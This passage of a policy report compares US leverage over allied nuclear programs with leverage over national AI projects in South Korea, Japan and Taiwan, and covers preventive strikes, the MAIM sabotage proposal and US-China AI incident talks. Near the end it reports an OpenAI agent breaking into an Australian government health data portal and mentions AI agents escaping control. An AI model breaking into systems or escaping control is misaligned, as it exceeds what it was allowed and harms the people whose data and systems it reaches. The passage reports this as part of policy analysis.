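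Tariffs can take effect within weeks and would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the rate on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent because the country's parliament had been slow to approve its promised investment. South Korea sells the United States roughly $120 billion of goods a year. A ten-point increase on half of those goods would add about $6 billion a year in tariffs, well above the $3.5 billion that Seoul has planned for its entire frontier project. American importers would bear part of that cost, and Seoul might hold back some of the $350 billion it has agreed to invest. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them, so he has had to use other laws.

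A threat to end American protection would alarm Seoul, Tokyo or Taipei at once, but carrying it out would take much longer and would weaken Washington's own position against China and North Korea. Congress has also restricted spending on any cut below the 28,500 American troops now in South Korea. Donald Rumsfeld could warn Seoul in 1976 that the whole relationship was at stake because the dispute was over a nuclear bomb, but the same warning about a language model would be hard to believe. Washington could more credibly limit the intelligence it shares, as it did with Seoul in 2026 over the unification minister's remarks.

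| Lever | How quickly it would slow a national AI project | Cost to Washington | Counterpart in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | At once before delivery, perhaps a year after it | Up to $39 billion of sales to South Korea | Reactor credits and fuel |
| Chip-design software | Months or years, and only for home-grown chips | Lost sales and, in Taiwan, delays to American chips | Technical cooperation |
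| Models and cloud services | Hours, but with little effect on training | Lost customers and allies' trust | None |
| Tariffs | Weeks, through pressure on other exporters | Higher prices and less foreign investment | None in the American plan |
| Security guarantee | At once as a threat, many months as a withdrawal | A weaker position in Asia | A warning about "political and security relationships" |

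### What the allies could withhold

A halt in deliveries of Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory would do damage sooner than an American embargo on accelerators. Under an embargo, South Korean developers could keep using the chips they have, whereas without South Korean memory Nvidia could not finish new chips once its stock ran out, probably within weeks or a few months.

South Korea has also acquired better legal tools for slowing chip exports. From September 2026, it added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the goods that need an export license, according to the law firm Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). Exporters must now verify the end user before they apply and suspend shipment if the transaction no longer appears to match the license. The changes follow lists that Seoul shares with other governments, and they don't target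 the United States. But officials could use them to delay a delivery without announcing a ban, provided the list covered the product.

Washington could retaliate against Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large share of their ordinary memory in China with American equipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let them ship this equipment to their Chinese factories, then approved shipments for 2026 under annual licenses. They therefore need American approval every year, whatever happens to the national AI project.

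After the June cutoff, Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, told Nam that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner and so keep its access to the best American models. This would give Washington a reason to include South Korean organizations the next time it grants exemptions.

### Would Seoul believe an American threat?

An ally should believe a threat if carrying it out would leave Washington better off than tolerating the project would. In symbols:

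*H* > *C* + *q* × *R*

Here *H* is the harm Washington expects from the ally's project, *C* is the direct loss from the punishment, *q* is the chance that the ally retaliates, and *R* is the loss that retaliation would cause the United States.

In 1975 the United States had a strong reason to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, because the plant could have led to a South Korean bomb. The United States risked little more than a reactor sale by opposing the purchase, and American industry did not depend on anything South Korea made.

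For a complete embargo on accelerators today, *C* is about $39 billion. If a halt in memory shipments would cost American companies $200 billion and had a 5 percent chance of happening, the risk of retaliation would add $10 billion. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that mutual dependence is only part of the problem, because even with no risk of retaliation, an embargo would make sense only if the South Korean model threatened at least $39 billion of harm. Taiwan could do far more damage, since losing TSMC's output would stop production of most American accelerators. If that cost $1 trillion, the same 5 percent chance would add $50 billion.

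Washington could also embargo only the project. Blocking its 10,000 Rubin chips and their equipment, which cost about $2.9 billion, would be much cheaper than a full embargo, so the threat would be more credible. But a narrow embargo would also be easier to evade, because Seoul could borrow accelerators from Samsung, Naver or other buyers unless Washington extended the ban to them.

Mutual dependence makes American threats less believable than they were in 1975, but the low stakes probably matter more. Lim's rough judgment is that the United States has 50 percent of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40 percent and everyone else 10 percent, which helps explain why Washington has little reason to fear a South Korean model.

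That could change if an allied model became dangerous in the wrong hands. Lee reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants the frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats, but a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The news site Semafor, cited by Nam, reported that Washington acted against Anthropic in June out of concern that a China-linked group had gained access to a model. If hackers could steal a comparable model from a South Korean company, Washington would have a much stronger motive to intervene. It would probably ask for better security before asking Seoul to give up the model.

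### What Washington has done

The United States has mostly supplied the national AI projects of South Korea and Japan. In October 2025, the same month Nvidia promised chips to South Korea, the United States signed technology agreements with both countries that included cooperation on AI. Taiwan has no frontier project for the United States to oppose.

At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, advised other countries to adopt the best technology available "while your national champions work to develop their own", MeriTalk reports. He also called complete technological self-containment unrealistic for any country, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. Washington is thus encouraging allies to develop their own models as long as they build on American technology.

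The American AI Exports Program helps companies sell foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* reports that at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. Companies from allied countries may join, and an approved package may get quicker review of its export licenses. A South Korean developer could therefore obtain accelerators more easily by joining an American group, but it would become more dependent on American hardware. The arrangement resembles the advance consent to reprocess spent nuclear fuel that the United States gave Japan in 1988, since Washington makes a sensitive activity easier on terms it sets.

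The program could still weaken national models by taking their customers. A bank or ministry that buys an American package has less need for a model from LG or Upstage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends using the program to help American companies find roles in South Korea's sovereign AI strategy. But the program may not change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

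A planned data center in South Korea shows how such cooperation can work. The New York start-up Reflection AI and the retail group Shinsegae intend to build a 250-megawatt site with Nvidia servers, which they say will offer "fully sovereign" frontier capabilities. TAG24's *Trump administration touts South Korea data center deal as win* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as saying that America's job was to make sure its allies "are building it with us". At the earlier estimate of 100 megawatts per 50,000 accelerators, the site could run about 125,000 and repeat Grok 4's training run in under two months. But Reflection AI is an American company, so Washington could send it an order like the one Anthropic received.

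Washington's clearest complaint is about who gets the contracts. In its 2026 report on trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objected that South Korea's science ministry had limited bids to supply accelerators in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. The South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) replied that the report disregarded the country's security needs. The ministry was already buying American chips, so the dispute is about which companies sell and run the systems. USTR (2026) credits tariffs with opening foreign markets, so a tariff threat over these purchases is easier to imagine than one over the model itself. The same report calls Taiwan highly cooperative, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *2026 USTR Report*.

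South Korea and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, along with the United States and seven other countries. The declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protecting AI technology and supply chains from hostile actors and favors "building trusted capabilities across the participants". It contains nothing against national models. A week later, Seoul and Washington were discussing joint AI projects in other countries and training for South Korean students, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica*. Pax Silica is the American-led group behind the declaration. Taiwan takes part in the group, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but was not among the declaration's first signatories.

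### What the comparison with 1975 lacks

No treaty forbids a national frontier model. South Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few months before Washington began its campaign against the plutonium plant, so American officials could argue that the plant endangered a promise Seoul had just made. They would have no comparable promise to cite against a South Korean model. The San Francisco Declaration mentions technologies whose "misuse" could endanger the participants' security, and Washington might try to apply that word to an ally. But The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration.

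Private companies also do much of South Korea's AI development. In 1975 Ambassador Sneider could take his objections to the ministers who controlled the French contract. President Lee could cancel the government's frontier project, but LG, SK Telecom and Upstage could keep training models on their own accelerators. Washington can press these companies directly, because many South Korean technology firms depend on American suppliers, customers or investors. Samsung, for example, is building a chip factory in Texas and could not easily ignore a request from the Commerce Department.

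A finished model would be much harder to take away than plutonium. Taiwan could hand over its plutonium and dismantle its laboratory, but a company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. The United States therefore has the most leverage before training begins, while the ally is still waiting for its accelerators.

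## When rivals strike first

The United States could stop its allies' nuclear work by withholding exports and loans. A rival usually has nothing comparable to withhold, so it may try to destroy the plants before they yield a weapon. Governments have seldom done this outside a war, and nobody has attacked Japan's plants. Some AI strategists expect great powers to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects for the same reason. China would have little reason to sabotage a U.S. ally's project that trails the frontier, but it might have reason to sabotage an American company's data center in an allied country.

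### Why a bargain can fail

War is wasteful, so two governments that understand each other's strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they sometimes can't. A state that is gaining strength would like to use concessions to keep its rival from attacking, but the rival knows the state can take them back once it is stronger. The rival may therefore fight while it still has the advantage.

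A simplified version of Powell's condition shows when this happens. Let everything the two states are contesting be worth 1. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and p₂ later. War would cost the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R, and δ is the weight they give to the future. For the declining state, war now beats the best available peace if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_D + δc_R

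Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.3 to 0.6, war costs each side 0.1, and δ is 0.9. The left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.19, so the declining state attacks. If it fights today, it wins with probability 0.7, which is worth 0.6 after the cost of war. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.5 by fighting later and will not settle for less. That 0.5 is worth 0.45 today, which leaves the declining state at most 0.55, even if the rising state concedes everything in the meantime.

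If the declining state thinks the rise is only half likely, the later chance of winning averages 0.45 and the left side falls to 0.105, so waiting becomes the better choice. The table uses the same numbers, with a nuclear weapon as the cause of the rise.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of a bomb | Left side (right side is 0.19) | Value of the best peace | Value of war now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
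| 100% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Attack |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Attack |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.60 | Wait |

The break-even point is about 81 percent. Visible restraint, which Fuhrmann also makes a condition of latent deterrence, protects a state by keeping its rival's estimate below that point. The state's real intentions don't enter the calculation, so a government with no plan to build a bomb can still provoke an attack if its rival is convinced that it has such a plan.

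If the declining state's losses from attacking doubled to 0.2, war would be worth only 0.5 to it, and waiting would be better even if the rising state were certain to get the bomb. A patron that promises to defend the rising state raises those losses, so it can prevent an attack without changing anyone's view of the program.

Powell acknowledges in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the shift in power must be very large for the argument to hold, and that a threatened state can often offset a rival's gains by arming itself. A nuclear weapon is one of the few things that could change the balance so abruptly. The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas an air raid on a nuclear plant may only delay the program. But a raid is usually much less destructive than a war, so a government might choose one even when the formula would rule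 out an invasion.

Powell also shows that a state may prefer war if it would otherwise have to pay for strong defenses indefinitely. Waiting can also be dangerous when the side that strikes first has a large advantage. The same reasoning would apply to a nuclear program that is about to move underground, because a government that waits may lose its only chance to destroy it.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

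Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or material in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had already begun. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers set back the plant's production the next year. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear plants but missed some because it didn't know where they were or that they existed.

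Israel carried out the two best-known raids outside a war. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs. In September 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar, which North Korea was helping to build and which had not started running. Ehud Olmert, by then Israel's prime minister, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be easy but refused because he expected bombing a country without warning to cause "severe blowback". After the raid, few governments condemned Israel.

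The raids had different results. Iraq made a determined effort to build a bomb between 1981 and 1991, so the loss of Osiraq did not end its ambitions and may have strengthened them. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, a raid can push a program underground and give other countries a false sense of security, which fits Iraq well. Silverstone (2019), in *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, argues that in most historical cases the attacker created the greater danger it had hoped to avoid, by deepening the rivalry and the desire for revenge. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but it had relied on foreign help and fell into civil war four years after the raid, so it would have struggled to rebuild it even if its government had wanted to.

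### Iran in 2025 and after

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iranian authorities said more than 1,000 people had died.

The dispute beforehand was partly about the probability in the table. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel and the United States were assessing much the same enrichment program, but the Israeli government said Iran was close to having a weapon, while Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not believe Iran was building one.

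More than a decade before the 2025 attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann expected a raid there to be much less likely to succeed than the raids on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had several crucial plants and each of those countries had only one. The 2025 attacks severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but after Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, inspectors could no longer verify where its 60 percent enriched uranium was or how much had survived. Outsiders therefore knew less about the most dangerous part of the program than they had before the attacks.

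Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in early 2026, in a larger war. Their return to war within a year suggests that the first attack had gained them less time than they wanted. *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026), published by Beyond Nuclear International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, describes the Bushehr power reactor as a potentially catastrophic target.

### Plans that governments dropped

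Governments have considered attacks more often than they have carried them out. President John F. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's plants, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. South Korea considered raiding North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon as early as 1991. The table lists five of the best-documented cases, mostly from Fuhrmann's account.

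| Target | Who considered an attack | Why it did not happen | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | Military cost | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Israel struck Egypt first | Built an arsenal it has never acknowledged |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | Washington would not help | Built six bombs |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Fear of condemnation, among other reasons | Tested bombs in 1998 |
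| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Military cost and a diplomatic agreement | Tested a bomb in 2006 |

All five countries whose nuclear programs were considered for attack but spared acquired nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq and Syria, which were attacked, never did. This comparison is not a fair test of attacking early, because leaders tended to drop the plans that looked hardest or most dangerous. A raid on China or North Korea could have started a major war and still failed.

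Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for general causes by comparing the attacks and serious plans with cases in which nobody considered an attack. They write on Good Authority, a political science site, that Israel's raid on Syria prompted the project. Past wars between two countries and a highly authoritarian government in the target state each made an attack more likely. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. When Fuhrmann surveyed the record, every state without nuclear weapons that had suffered such an attack was undemocratic.

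Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter states that felt seriously threatened. This is surprising, because such fears apparently helped stop India and the United States from attacking. The likely reason is that the study counted serious plans together with attacks. These fears may do much more to stop a cabinet from approving a plan than from requesting one.

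Fuhrmann also devotes a chapter of *Influence Without Arms*, "Backlash", to preventive attacks. In his talk about the book, he said rivals are especially hard to reassure.

### Why nobody has attacked Japan

China has not bombed Japan, though Japan's history and plutonium alone would make it look like a possible target. Japan fought a brutal war in China and ruled Korea as a colony, and Chinese officials have often warned it about its plutonium stockpile.

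American protection is probably the strongest reason no rival has attacked Japan's nuclear plants. *Seeking the Bomb* describes how some states that want a nuclear option rely on a great power to protect them from their enemies. Japan hosts about 50,000 American troops, so an attack on its plants would risk war with the United States. In Powell's model, that risk greatly increases the attacker's expected losses.

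A Japanese bomb would also change the balance less than an Iraqi one would have changed it for Israel. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and North Korea has dozens, and both could retaliate against a nuclear-armed Japan. They also have good reason to think Japan will not build a bomb, because inspectors have watched its plants for decades. The rise in Japan's power is therefore smaller and less probable than the one in the worked example.

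An attack could not remove Japan's capability either. Most of its plutonium is in Europe, and the rest is at several sites in Japan. Bombing those sites would give Japan a strong reason to build a weapon with what it had left.

South Korea and Taiwan help to separate these explanations. In the 1970s both had authoritarian governments, secret weapons programs and neighbors they had fought. They had most of the features that invite an attack, yet neither was attacked, and democracy cannot be the reason. Their programs were small and far from a bomb, and their neighbors may have known little about them, but the most obvious thing they shared with Japan was American protection. Taiwan lost its defense treaty in 1979 and continued its weapons work without being attacked, perhaps because China expected Washington to stop it.

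An ally that wants nuclear latency as insurance has most reason to move toward a bomb when it doubts its patron, which is also when a rival has least to fear from attacking it. A government that waited for the alliance to fail before building an enrichment plant would start its most provocative work when it was least protected.

### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

An AI project could, in principle, alarm a rival for the same reason a bomb program would. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, consider a government that tries to build AI far more capable than anyone else's. Its rivals might fear that it will succeed and dominate them, or that it will lose control of what it has built. Either fear would give them a reason to stop the project.

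Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without a devastating reply. A rival might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would gain by bidding for dominance.

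*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and says it is not calling for attacks. It contrasts MAIM with proposals to win a monopoly on superintelligence or to disable the world's AI chips in a single act. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear which projects would provoke a response and how that response would escalate, and that they build data centers away from cities.

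The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under MAIM, a state would stop a rival's project before it finished, which is closer to Israel's raid on Osiraq than to the retaliation threatened under mutual assured destruction. This is deterrence by denial, which avoids the long delay that weakens a latent nuclear threat, but only if the saboteur can do enough damage each time.

### Objections to MAIM

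*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to build AI as capable as people, is partly sympathetic to MAIM. If MAIM worked, nobody would build superintelligence, and fear of sabotage would slow both sides down. But better surveillance and stronger computer security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. That would leave governments with only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

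Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an interruption delays them but rarely makes them lose the whole run. Judging by how fast the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising, saboteurs would have to disrupt a project for about seven months to set it back by the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Around 2010, malicious software known as Stuxnet, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The sabotage delayed the program, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on to enrich far more uranium.

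A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but a government that covertly sabotages a data center will want the damage to look like an accident. If the victim believes it was an accident, it learns nothing about the risk of continuing. If it suspects a rival after a real accident, it may retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, questioned in 2025 whether governments would know that a rival was close to superintelligence, and whether they could reliably stop it by force. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs red lines that both sides can recognize early enough to act on.

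### Detection and a clear threshold

Outsiders can at least measure how much uranium a country has and how highly it is enriched, although Israel and American intelligence still disagreed about Iran.

AI has no measure as definite as those for nuclear programs. A limit on computation would miss an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5. A limit on what models can do would better reflect what rivals fear, but they could not test a model they had no access to. No government has said it would treat a training run above South Korea's reporting threshold as a provocation.

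Rehman, in his Modern War Institute essay, expects even the country that builds superintelligence to recognize it only gradually, and notes that there may be no single moment when everyone realizes it exists. A saboteur that waited for certainty might therefore act too late, while one that acted on suspicion would attack many harmless projects. In Powell's terms, a rival would attack only if it put the chance of a decisive rise above about 81 percent, and outsiders could rarely be that sure. Uncertainty therefore protects most AI projects, unless an attacker would lose very little by attacking, as may well be true of cyberattacks.

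The opportunity to sabotage a project is also brief, because a finished model is easy to copy. A rival that waited could lose its chance within months. This is Powell's problem of a closing opportunity, and it would push a worried government to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

### Would sabotage reach an American ally?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned with the major powers, and for now there is little reason to apply their idea to Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea hopes to build models nearly as good as the best ones China already has. Suppose a successful Korean project raised South Korea's chance of prevailing in a conflict with China from 0.30 to 0.32. With the same δ of 0.9, the left side of the condition would be slightly below zero, so China would gain nothing by attacking even if the attack cost it nothing.

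The United States has even less reason to sabotage an ally's project. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that Washington would have attacked British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s to delay a British bomb. American officials can stop a shipment of AI accelerators with much less risk than sabotage would carry.

American projects on allied soil could be more exposed. If an American company trained a frontier model at a site like the one Reflection AI plans in South Korea, China might see it as part of an American bid for dominance and think an attack there less risky than one in Texas. A rival that wanted to slow American AI as a whole could also target Taiwan's chip factories. In both cases the ally would suffer mainly for its part in the American effort, rather than for its own model.

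American protection covers such attacks less clearly than it covers an invasion. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under their security treaty, and Washington and Seoul have since extended their alliance to cyberspace. Neither arrangement specifies how much damage to a private data center would bring a military response. An attacker could exploit this uncertainty through covert sabotage, because the victim would first have to prove who did it.

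Rehman notes that Washington has not said which American AI companies are off limits, or whether its nuclear protection would cover important computing sites in a war. He thinks this ambiguity could tempt an adversary. He suggests that the government publish red lines and add the most sensitive laboratories and data centers to its list of critical infrastructure. An allied government could ask for the same promise, but Washington would probably decide how to protect its own companies first.

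### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI directly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed on new safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting exchanges on how to test advanced models before release.

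Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a modest arrangement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows.

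A warning channel could reduce the risk under MAIM that a government mistakes an accident for sabotage. If a Chinese data center failed, Beijing could ask Washington whether it knew the cause. The channel would not settle which AI projects either side considered intolerable, and nobody has reported an agreement on that. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would probably be much more willing to report an accident than an attack of its own.

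The reported agenda has no role for third countries. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which would at least give other countries a voice, though Taiwan is not a UN member. None of these reports describes a limit on allied AI projects or a promise not to interfere with them.

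The kind of incident the channel is for already affects other countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If the channel connected only Washington and Beijing, Australia would still have to rely on OpenAI or the US government for a warning. If a South Korean model broke into a Chinese network, South Korea would need a separate line to Beijing or would have to ask Washington to explain on its behalf.

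## How China and North Korea respond to their neighbors' capabilities

China and North Korea respond to neighbors with nuclear latency by complaining, raising the matter at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and at treaty conferences, restricting trade, testing missiles and building up their own forces, but they have not attacked them. Most of their responses to latency itself have been complaints and diplomacy. China's trade penalties on Japan began with a quarrel over Taiwan, and North Korea uses its neighbors' plans to justify weapons it was already building. Neither government appears to regard a Japanese or South Korean AI model as a strategic threat.

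### China's complaints about Japanese plutonium

Chinese officials have objected to Japan's plutonium for more than a decade. In February 2014 the foreign ministry expressed strong concern about 331 kilograms that Britain, the United States and France had supplied for research during the Cold War. Much of it was weapon-grade, and the total equaled about 41 significant quantities. Japan agreed a month later to give up the material and shipped it to the United States in 2016. In October 2015 Fu Cong, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee that the plutonium stored in Japan was enough for about 1,350 warheads.

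In 2026 Chinese officials began to describe a Japanese bomb as a present danger. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, promised to "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons", as Jiji Press reported in *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*. Another Chinese delegate said the threat had become real when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister. In June, Zhang Xiaogang, a defense ministry spokesman, called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons "a real, rather than potential, threat", according to China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026). He was responding to a proposal from Takaichi's party for new missile submarines, and to talks between Tokyo and Washington about American nuclear protection.

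Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, then said that discussions about having nuclear weapons should be held "without taboo" (The Standard, *China urges Japan to abide by Three Non-Nuclear Principles*). Another Chinese defense ministry spokesman had already objected to similar remarks in July (People's Daily, *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line that should never be crossed"*, 2026). In September, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said that Japan's treaty obligations left "no room for negotiation" (Xinhua, *Japan should be urged to abide by Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, 2026).

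China has also made its case in formal settings. It issued a working paper on Japanese nuclear armament in April, and Global Times' *China flags Japan's nuclear development at UN NPT review, urges vigilance* reported three Chinese warnings at the UN within days. Sun criticized Japan again at a UN disarmament committee in October, according to Global Times' *Chinese envoy condemns Japan's remilitarization push at UN* (2026). At the IAEA's board meeting in March, however, China's ambassador spoke about Fukushima and pressed Japan on nuclear safety and waste water, according to People's Daily's *Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident in essence man-made disaster*. He left out plutonium, probably because the speech marked the accident's fifteenth anniversary.

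The plutonium figures in China's working paper on Japan are accurate. Global Times' *China releases Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* reports that Japan had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, including 8.6 tonnes held in Japan, both Japanese government figures. Chinese officials stretch these figures. Zhang Hanhui, the ambassador to Russia, wrote for the Russian state news agency TASS that the stock was enough for about 5,500 warheads, but that includes plutonium held in Britain and France. The 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about 1,075. The working paper also says Japan has an operational reprocessing plant, although Rokkasho has not entered service.

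China's own record weakens its complaint. It agreed in 1997 to report its civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year, as Japan does, but as of 2025 its most recent report covered the end of 2016.

At the review conference in New York, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, replied to China that Japan's principles forbid bringing in nuclear weapons and that its nuclear work is entirely peaceful. The claim of peaceful work is well supported, because the IAEA has found no sign of diversion. But Takaichi's government was already reviewing the ban on admitting nuclear weapons, which weakens the first claim.

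The Chinese warnings seldom specify what Japan would have to do to provoke a punishment, or what the punishment would be. In *Stay highly vigilant against and resolutely thwart Japanese right wing's nuclear ambitions* (China Military Online, 2026), Zhao Xuelin, an engineer at China's state nuclear company, wrote that Japan's leaders would "ultimately pay a heavy price" for bringing in American nuclear weapons, but he did not say what would happen to them. A red line works best when both sides can recognize a violation, and "nuclear ambition" is not an act that anyone can observe. The Chinese campaign therefore looks more like an effort to make the Japanese debate politically risky than like preparation for a particular response.

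### Trade penalties

China penalized Japan after a remark about Taiwan. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. A week later China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan. It then stopped buying Japanese seafood, which it had only recently begun to accept again. Officials cited missing paperwork on monitoring water from Fukushima, but China's foreign ministry also said the prime minister's remarks had left Japanese seafood without a market in China.

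In January 2026 China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's armed forces and to anyone whose work would strengthen them. The ministry cited the Taiwan remarks as the reason. In February it barred such exports to 20 Japanese companies and institutions and put another 20 on a watch list, saying it wanted to stop Japan's "remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions.

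The February ban is the closest China has come to punishing Japan for its latency, but its targets fit China's wider military complaint better than its nuclear one. They were mainly shipbuilding, aerospace and defense electronics businesses belonging to groups such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, along with the National Defense Academy and the space agency. The ban did not include Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which is building Rokkasho and would probably have been one of the first targets if China were mainly worried about plutonium.

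China has also punished South Korea, but not for its nuclear plans. In 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defense system whose radar, Beijing said, could look into China. China stopped group tours to South Korea and closed dozens of Chinese stores belonging to Lotte, which had provided the land. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the submarine builder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US investigation of Chinese shipping. The sanctions came two weeks before Donald Trump approved South Korea's nuclear-powered submarines.

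### China and South Korea's submarines

The submarine plan gave China an obvious opportunity to treat South Korea as it treats Japan, since the same deal with Washington promises South Korea a path toward enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025, China's ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, objected that the plan directly concerned the nonproliferation regime and regional stability, according to TRT World's *China voices concern as South Korea seeks nuclear-powered submarine*. But he spent part of the same news conference warning the alliance against "playing with fire" over Taiwan.

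Commentators were harsher. In Global Times' *ROK military reportedly starts nuclear-powered submarine acquisition process*, the military analyst Wang Yunfei argued that the seas around South Korea are too shallow for such submarines and that the country's existing weapons already meet its needs. He concluded that the submarines might lead to a South Korean nuclear arsenal. Another analyst, Song Zhongping, blamed AUKUS, the pact under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the Chinese government presumably did not mind these views, but officials did not adopt Wang's warning about a bomb.

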